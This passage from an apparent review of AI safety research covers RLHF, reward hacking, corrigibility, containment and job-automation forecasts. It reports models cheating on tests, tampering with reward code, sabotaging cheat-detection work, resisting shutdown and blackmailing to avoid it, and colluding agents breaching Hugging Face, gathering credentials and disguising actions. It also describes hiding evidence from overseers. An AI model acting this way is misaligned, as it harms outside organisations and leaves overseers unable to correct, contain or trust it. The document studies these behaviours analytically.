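OpenAI then applied the method to language models, first for summarizing texts and later for following instructions in general. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages. The contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, using about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their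 rankings. Finally, the language model practised on 31,000 more prompts to maximize

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model after the first stage. The second term is a penalty for answers that have become much more probable than they were before. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

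The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons between the largest versions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required relying on a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced somewhat less toxic text but was no less biased.

The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which limits how well a single reward can represent their preferences. When raters disagree because they want different things, a model trained on all their rankings tends to favour the majority. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

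### From human raters to written principles

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to do without the separate reward model, called direct preference optimization. The best possible model for the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x.

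The last term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the comparison formula and train the model directly on people's choices. For example, suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B. The model then implies that people prefer A with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Other variants require even less from raters, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which *InstructionCP* (2024) describes briefly and in which people only mark single answers as desirable or undesirable.

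Anthropic replaced many of the human raters with a model. In its "constitutional AI" method, from December 2022, a language model criticized and revised its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and developers trained it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human comparisons about harm, while people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. Documents of this kind have since become much longer. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a detailed account of how its models should behave, in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 that explains the reasons behind its principles at length.

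These documents partly reverse the reasoning of 2015, when the drafters thought writing values down was impractical because a machine would lack the background needed to interpret them. Language models acquire much of that background from human text, so developers can write principles in ordinary prose and expect the models to interpret them sensibly most of the time.

Developers in 2025 and 2026 combined all these sources of reward with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. The leading companies don't publish the exact mix, but some makers of open models have described theirs. DeepSeek trained an early version of its R1 model, released in January 2025, entirely on rewards computed by fixed rules, because it had found that models exploit learned reward models during large-scale training. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 using both automatic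 checks and the model's own grades of its answers against written criteria.

### When optimization exploits the reward

A reward model fitted to human choices only estimates what people want, and training favours answers it scores highly, including those it scores too highly by mistake. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized answers against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

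When they simply generated n answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the improvement according to the large model closely followed

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty above.) The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β, after which further optimization makes the answers worse than no optimization at all. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. The curve describes how two models diverge, so it only suggests what would happen with real people.

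Something similar happened in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI predicted in 2016 that more capable systems would find more loopholes in their training and tests. The newest evidence fits this prediction. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to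 estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

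METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Few tasks are long enough to test such a model, so how a handful of attempts are treated can change the result enormously. OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, according to the trade publication R&D World.

Cheating on a test doesn't change a model's training reward, so it differs slightly from what the drafters described. The most likely explanation is that training rewarded similar shortcuts, though METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat. The problem doesn't necessarily grow with every new model. Anthropic said in May 2025 that, on tasks prone to shortcuts, its Claude 4 models took them 65% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

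There is less evidence that models take direct control of their reward. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the program that computed its reward. The model rewrote the program in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. The researchers had designed the training to encourage this, so the experiment shows that milder forms of cheating can lead to tampering, but not that tampering is common.

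Hidden cheating would be a more serious problem than open cheating. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, it eventually cheated without writing the plans down. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warned that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but says the review changed none of its conclusions.

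"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" correctly warned that capable systems would exploit errors in how people measure success. It also predicted that systems would directly control the reward, but the evidence for this comes mainly from experiments designed to provoke it.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a reward or an example that is accurate but incomplete. The agent that ran past the coin in Langosco and colleagues' video game was a simple case, and language models have produced much stranger cases.

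In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions, it said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity, or gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

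They also trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a computer security class. That model showed almost no misalignment. The two training sets contained the same answers and differed only in the apparent reason for giving them. The first model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would secretly give people unsafe code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't infer people's motives from their behaviour alone. Developers who train a model on examples of behaviour have the reverse problem, because the examples don't determine which motive the model will learn.

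Reward hacking can produce the same effect. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When they asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. This supports the view that what a model learns from an act depends partly on what the act appears to mean.

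### Whether RLHF counts as value learning

Those who count learning from human preferences as part of the research proposed in 2015 can point to the shared idea that the system infers the reward from human choices, so nobody has to write it down. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could be seen as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which people act only by stating preferences. The theory is similar too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses the same mathematical framework to describe what people's behaviour and their comparisons each leave undetermined about the reward. Supporters can also point to practical results, since current models can discuss how a law applies to an unusual case with the flexibility that the 2015 drafters thought machines might lack.

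Critics reply that the method learns what raters approve of rather than what people value. Raters may approve of a confident falsehood if they can't check it. Developers also usually finish training a model before they release it, whereas the drafters asked for systems that acquire values at run-time. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want, because uncertainty gives it a reason to ask and to accept correction. Taylor and colleagues similarly wanted systems that detect when their experience doesn't settle what people would prefer. The standard method, however, produces a single reward estimate and trains the model to maximize it as though it were correct.

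In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rejected the shared premise that AI should target people's preferences, because these are often incomplete, change over time and conflict with other people's. They argued that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. Written constitutions come closer to this than reward models do, though companies still write most of the text.

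The critics are right that RLHF doesn't give a model an explicit estimate of the user's values to revise at run time, though the model does adapt to what the user asks for in a conversation. As supporters say, RLHF does address the problem that led the drafters to this item, which was how to give a system goals that nobody can specify by hand. It works well enough for useful assistants, but the evidence on reward hacking shows why it may not be good enough for much more powerful systems.

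### Grade

Value learning counts as *changed* in both periods. Developers have added written principles and automatic checks to human comparisons, which has moved the work even further from inferring values by watching people.

Inverse reinforcement learning would be *active* in both periods if judged as an engineering technique. Many independent groups use it to train robots and to predict drivers' choices, and they compare methods on the same simulated robotics tasks. Research on using it to find out what people really value is *small* in both periods. Much of the best-known work came from Russell's group, and the independent theory has done more to show the approach's limits than to produce a method developers could use.

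## Experiments and incidents on shutdown, resource-seeking and containment

A system that has learned the wrong values is much less dangerous if people can still correct it or switch it off. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* warned that they might not be able to, because an agent pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown. It also has a reason to acquire things that help with almost any task, such as information, protection from disruption and freedom of action. Philosophers call these aims instrumental because the agent pursues them to complete its task and needn't value them for their own sake.

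The drafters suggested designing corrigible agents, which would not resist shutdown, and giving agents "domestic" goals, limited in scope, so that they would have little use for extra resources. They also wanted experiments on simple systems that resist shutdown or seek resources as a means to other goals. As a fallback, they proposed "containers" for systems that might misbehave. They thought it might be easier to design a container together with the system inside it than to build one that could hold any system.

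### Agents that accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues at MIRI set four requirements for corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a broken shutdown button, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Most later theory concerns only the first requirement.

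That requirement is already hard to meet. Suppose an agent values carrying on at U and shutdown at P, and somebody will press its shutdown button with probability p. Its expected value is

U + p(P − U).

Suppose an outcome is worth 10 to an agent if its shutdown button is not pressed and 0 if it is. The agent does best by making a press as unlikely as possible. Leaving the chance of a press at 50% is worth 5, and interfering to lower it to 10% is worth 9. If programmers try to fix this by making shutdown worth 20, the agent does best by pressing the button itself. It has a reason to interfere unless the two values are equal. Soares and colleagues tried adding a correction that keeps them equal, but found that an agent indifferent to its button also has no reason to keep the button working or to build it into a successor. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version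 of the problem, using assumptions about consistent preferences instead of numerical values.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that doesn't know whether the action it is considering would be good for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4.

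| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to someone who decides at random | ½ × 1.2 = 0.6 |

A human with good judgment blocks the action only when it is harmful, so the robot gains by leaving the off switch under human control. If the human judges correctly with probability q, whether or not the action is harmful, deferring is worth 10.8q − 4.8. This exceeds 1.2 when q is above 5/9, so the robot gains by deferring even to a human who is right only slightly more often than chance.

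The gain from deferring disappears as the robot becomes confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.78, while deferring to a judge who is right 95% of the time is worth only about 9.40. Acting at once is fine if the robot's confidence is justified. But Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programming error in the robot's model of what people might want can remove its incentive to obey, and people need an off switch most when they have made such an error. Sven Neth added in 2025 that a robot might not value the information it would get by deferring, or might not expect to learn people's real preferences from their decisions.

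Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's mathematics but thinks it leaves out what people communicate when they ask an agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to ignoring the request. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only what happens next. This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a proof of danger, but it works only for agents that already care about people's wishes to some extent, and corrigibility is meant to protect people when agents don't.

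A newer proposal removes the preference for staying on directly. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds where they collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The training rewards an agent for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it has, and for being neutral about how long that is. Neutrality is measured by the entropy of the possible lengths,

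−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, it is highest when each has a probability of one half. The agents scored close to the maximum on both counts.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If a short game offers 1 coin and a longer one offers 100, an ordinary agent learns to extend the game and gets 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it scores the agent separately for each length. A company might accept the loss for an agent that could do serious damage, but probably not for one that books hotels.

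### How many goals lead to power

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a precise, general version of the instrumental argument, in which most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes make it best to keep more options open. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or carry on and then choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, shutdown comes first in a quarter of cases. With 99 other outcomes, it comes first in 1% of cases.

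The theorem counts possible goals without showing which ones training will produce. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to address this in 2023 by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward that would have produced the right behaviour during training. In a new situation, each reward that favours shutdown then has counterparts that favour some other state the agent can keep returning to, so shutdown becomes unlikely if the agent gives enough weight to the future.

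Thorstad argues that their assumption is implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Neural networks generalise similarly, though less reliably. Turner has also warned against treating his theorem as evidence about trained systems, because training need not produce agents that maximise a reward. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, found that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to favour keeping their options open, but that this only weakly supports fears of catastrophe.

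Thorstad also points out that when an agent has several goals, staying on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. The instrumental argument therefore needs a premise about how the agent weighs its goals. This narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. A system that gives almost all its weight to a narrow task would still have a reason to avoid interruption, and developers train agents to give tasks a lot of weight.

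The drafters had also asked how discounting affects resource-seeking. A simple case gives part of the answer. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 at every step, or earn nothing at the first step while it gathers a resource and then earn 2 at every later step. With discount factor γ, the first plan is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second 2γ/(1 − γ), so gathering is better whenever γ is above one half. An agent with γ = 0.4 wouldn't gather the resource, but it would also value a reward ten steps away at about a ten-thousandth of an immediate one, which makes it useless for long projects.

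### Penalties on side effects

Researchers tried to build agents with limited goals by penalizing changes the task didn't require. In *attainable utility preservation*, a method that Turner and colleagues developed around 2020, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus

λ × the average over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |.

Here Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal i after taking action a in state s, compared with doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for taking a direct route that breaks a vase, or 8 for going round it. Breaking the vase reduces its ability to achieve a second goal from 5 to 0. If λ = 1 and that is the only other goal, the direct route scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour scores 8. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so taking over a workshop that raised the robot's ability from 5 to 50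 would also lower its score.

The method needs no list of things to protect. In SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world, Turner and colleagues greatly reduced side effects using a single randomly generated extra goal. But the result depends on what the designer counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so a badly chosen penalty gives the robot an incentive to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

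Few researchers now work on such penalties, and developers of language models don't seem to use them in training. An assistant with access to a company's files has no obvious "do nothing" action to compare its other actions with, and nobody can calculate Qᵢ for most of what it might do. Developers instead state limits in ordinary language, restrict the agent's permissions, or have it ask before a risky step. In one OpenAI mode, for example, a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user.

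### Tests in small worlds

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which turned several of these problems into tests. In each test, an agent moves around a small grid. In one, the shortest route to the goal crosses a square where the agent may be stopped, but a detour takes it over a button that disables the interruption. In another, a box is in the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner where nobody can get it out. The agent sees only its reward for finishing the task, while the researchers also keep a hidden score for doing so safely. They tried two standard learning algorithms on eight tests, and neither solved them satisfactorily.

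An agent can learn to disable an interruption without any concept of shutdown. If half its attempts on the short route end early, that route earns less on average, and the agent learns to take the detour that disables the interruption. Whether this happens depends partly on the algorithm. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that an agent using Q-learning, a common method, can learn in the long run to act as if it won't be interrupted. Q-learning estimates a route's value by assuming the agent will choose the best action next, even when people force it to take a different one.

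The gridworlds were the simple systems that the drafters had asked for, but researchers learned little from them about language models, which already have a concept of shutdown and can follow an instruction to allow it.

### Language models told they will be shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad.

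These models had instructions to finish the problems and none to accept shutdown, so the high rates may only show which of two messages they prioritized. Telling them to allow shutdown was a fairer test of corrigibility. Resistance then fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its work, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

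Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at DeepMind argued that the instructions were still ambiguous about what a model was supposed to do. When they told three leading models to keep requesting problems and so trigger the shutdown, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the reason that a more capable system would replace the model and the old one would be wiped. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing this. But Palisade reported that some models resisted more often when told they would never run again. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the result, but perhaps not all of it.

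Anthropic gave its models a stronger motive in a 2025 test. Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that a manager planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it less frequent but did not eliminate it. In a follow-up, the model was asked to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the manager in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

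The rates are not forecasts, because Anthropic's researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid shutdown. Still, the result is hard to attribute to unclear wording, because the model recognised that blackmail was wrong and often did it anyway.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software using a particular flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and relied on isolated environments to keep them off the internet and separate from each other.

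The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

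According to OpenAI, the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

The trouble began with tasks that were impossible to solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work.

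Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. They didn't submit these answers because they believed an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. METR learned that OpenAI's scorer did no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way around the supposed check and attacked another company partly to learn more about it.

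### What the agents were after

METR used AI to analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
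| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers mattered less. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, and both relate to the test score. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

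The behavior in the third row is close to the resource-seeking that the drafters predicted. Agents collected credentials and computing access that they had no immediate use for, and some wrote that general capabilities would help the whole group. METR could not tell whether or how the agents used one set of administrator credentials they obtained.

The agents approached shutdown quite differently from what a simple reading of the 2015 argument suggests. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, to gather information for the others. One had a large budget left but reasoned that its own attempt was probably already lost. Another hesitated, tried to delay by two hours and then apparently agreed. The instrumental argument explains this better than a general wish to survive does, because under that argument an agent has no reason to keep running once doing so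 no longer serves its goal.

It also exposes a gap in the idea of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues imagined a single system with one shutdown button. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent would not have stopped the project, because the goal had spread across many copies.

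The agents did badly against their other requirements. They disguised some of their actions at Hugging Face with harmless-looking descriptions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained tampered entries, all apparently small trials. The tampering was aimed at the automated scorer, and METR found only weak signs of attempts to deceive people. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access because it saw this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

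METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records too long for people to read, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and expect that others remain. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says nothing important was removed without being disclosed.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A harmful software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These breaches are weaker evidence of bad motives because a model in such a test is supposed to attack something, so a mistake in the set-up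 can direct it at a real company. Judging motive depends mainly on whether the model realised the target was real and carried on.

### What tests and incidents have in common

In both the shutdown tests and the July attack, models bypassed limits that blocked an assigned task. Telling o3 to comply, however, reduced its resistance to shutdown from around 90% to 2%. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. These results are more encouraging for ordinary users than for a company running tens of thousands of agents at once, because a single agent that breaks a rule can pass what it finds to all the others.

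Neither kind of evidence shows that models have lasting goals of their own. For that, researchers would need to see a model pursue the same aim across unrelated tasks, or sacrifice success at its task for that aim. Nearly all the aims recorded in July came from the test. The main exception is a model's willingness to help other agents to its own detriment, but OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and that habit may have carried over.

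There is better evidence of lasting habits. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common as training went on, and that some had earned a reward. A model can learn to look for a way around every obstacle without having a particular goal, which may be nearly as bad for the people who have to contain it as if it had one. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and feared it might be the last.

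### Containers in practice

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* listed "tripwires" alongside containers, under the heading "Detection & Response". OpenAI's detection worked better than its response. Agents had begun leaving each other notes during training in May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents had not understood how important the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had failed to act on several signals.

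OpenAI now plans to use several independent barriers, assuming that agents will get through some of them, and to have AI systems test the barriers continuously. It will also monitor the agents' written reasoning. The 2015 research priorities paper suggested much the same, recommending anomaly detection and automated exploit-checkers to defend against attacks from "within".

### Grades

| Topic | 2020–2023 | 2026 |
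|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | *small* | *active* |
| Goals limited in scope | *small* | *changed* |
| Containment | *small* | *active* |

Corrigibility's rating rises because independent groups now test real models for it and developers use the results. Anthropic also asks Claude, in its constitution, not to undermine human oversight. The 2015 agenda called for both theoretical and practical work, so these tests count. The mathematical part alone would still rate as *small*, with a few philosophers and computer scientists working on it.

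Developers still work on the question of limited goals, but they now restrict what agents may do through instructions, permissions and reviews, with teams working on each. Research on the earlier method, side-effect penalties, has shrunk. The argument for rating this field *small* is that most of the newer measures limit an agent's actions but leave its goal as broad as before.

In the first period, containment work was mostly ordinary computer security, and only a handful of papers covered AI systems that might try to escape. Companies and governments now depend on containment whenever they test a capable agent, and the UK AI Security Institute publishes a toolkit for running such tests in isolation. The July attack showed that a leading company's containers could not hold its own models, but it doesn't lower the grade, because the grade measures activity.

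## Economic data on automation and jobs

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* begins with four questions about economics, covering jobs, markets, policies and the usefulness of GDP. Researchers could use existing records for this work instead of waiting for more capable machines.

### The 47% forecast

The 2015 research priorities document cited an already famous forecast about jobs. *The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2017), first circulated in 2013, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

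Frey and Osborne began with O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose nine O*NET ratings for things machines found hard, such as originality, persuasion, caring for others and working in cramped spaces. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from these ratings and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. They counted occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk.

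When Frey and Osborne tested the model on labels that weren't used to train it, it distinguished an automatable occupation from a safe one about 89% of the time. But this measures agreement with the people who chose the labels, who could have been wrong about the future. *The Future of Employment* makes "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that also depends on wages, regulation and the price of machines. Many people who repeated the 47% figure ignored this caveat.

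Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, argued that the labels themselves were poor. For example, the group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their work includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. The group also assumed that the data was available, but finding the information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

Another problem is that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in a survey of adult skills only about a quarter of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz and colleagues used that survey to estimate the risk from each worker's own tasks, and concluded that 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.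 GeekWire reported that a later OECD working paper put 14% of jobs in 32 countries at high risk. These estimates correct how Frey and Osborne generalised from their experts' 70 labels, but they still depend on the opinions behind those labels.

### How the ranking fared

These are some of the probabilities that Frey and Osborne published.

| Occupation | Estimated probability of full automation |
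|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Developers of application software | 4.2% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% |
| Dishwashers | 77% |
| Drivers of heavy trucks | 79% |

Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over transport, office and factory work first, and creative and social work only after a long pause. They got the order wrong, because generative AI became able to write, draw and program while most dishwashers and truck drivers kept their jobs. The low automation probabilities they gave for writers and developers aren't strictly wrong, since they refer to automating the whole job and companies still employ both.

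Frey and Osborne made this mistake because they thought computers were far from having knowledge as rich as a person's, which they said a computer would need to make a subtle joke. Training on enormous amounts of text later gave language models much of that knowledge. In a 2024 experiment, participants rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes written by people. Frey and Osborne also predicted that algorithms might learn to write programs from large collections of code, but their model still put application developers among the workers safest from automation, presumably because the job requires originality.

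*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* asked whether anyone could predict an industry's automation 20 years ahead, 10 years, 6 months or "Not at all". Evidently, people could not predict the automation of writing and programming ten years ahead.

Employment records are more mixed. A US government study found that 11 occupations thought to be threatened by AI grew by 13.9% on average between 2008 and 2018, according to the newsletter article *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*. The number of interpreters and translators grew by 49.4%. This is weak evidence about current AI, because most of that growth came before useful language models existed. Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 probabilities with changes in US employment up to 2018. They found that the probabilities added no useful information beyond whether a job was routine and whether it was manual, two categories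 economists had already used for years.

The 2013 ranking did better over a later period. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that employment grew less in occupations ranked as high or medium risk than in low-risk ones between 2019 and 2024. Occupations whose tasks people often gave to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, gained both jobs and pay. But the pandemic hit many low-paid service jobs during this period, so the comparison can't show that automation caused the slower growth in riskier occupations.

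### Why automation can create jobs

Predicting employment takes more than forecasting which tasks machines can do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a set of tasks, each done by a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. Automation removes workers from some tasks (the displacement effect), but it also lowers costs, so customers buy more and companies need more workers for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, such as maintaining websites.

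Suppose a translation agency handles 1,000 documents a month. Each takes ten steps at $10 of labour per step, so the agency pays $100,000 in wages. Software then takes over two of the steps at $5 each, which cuts the cost per document to $90. Assume that the price falls with the cost and that each 1% cut in price brings in 1% more documents. The agency now translates 1,100 documents and pays $80 in wages on each, or $88,000. If the software costs only $1 per step, the cost per document falls to $82 and wages come to $94,400. A much cheaper machine is therefore better for the workers than one that barely undercuts them, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technology.

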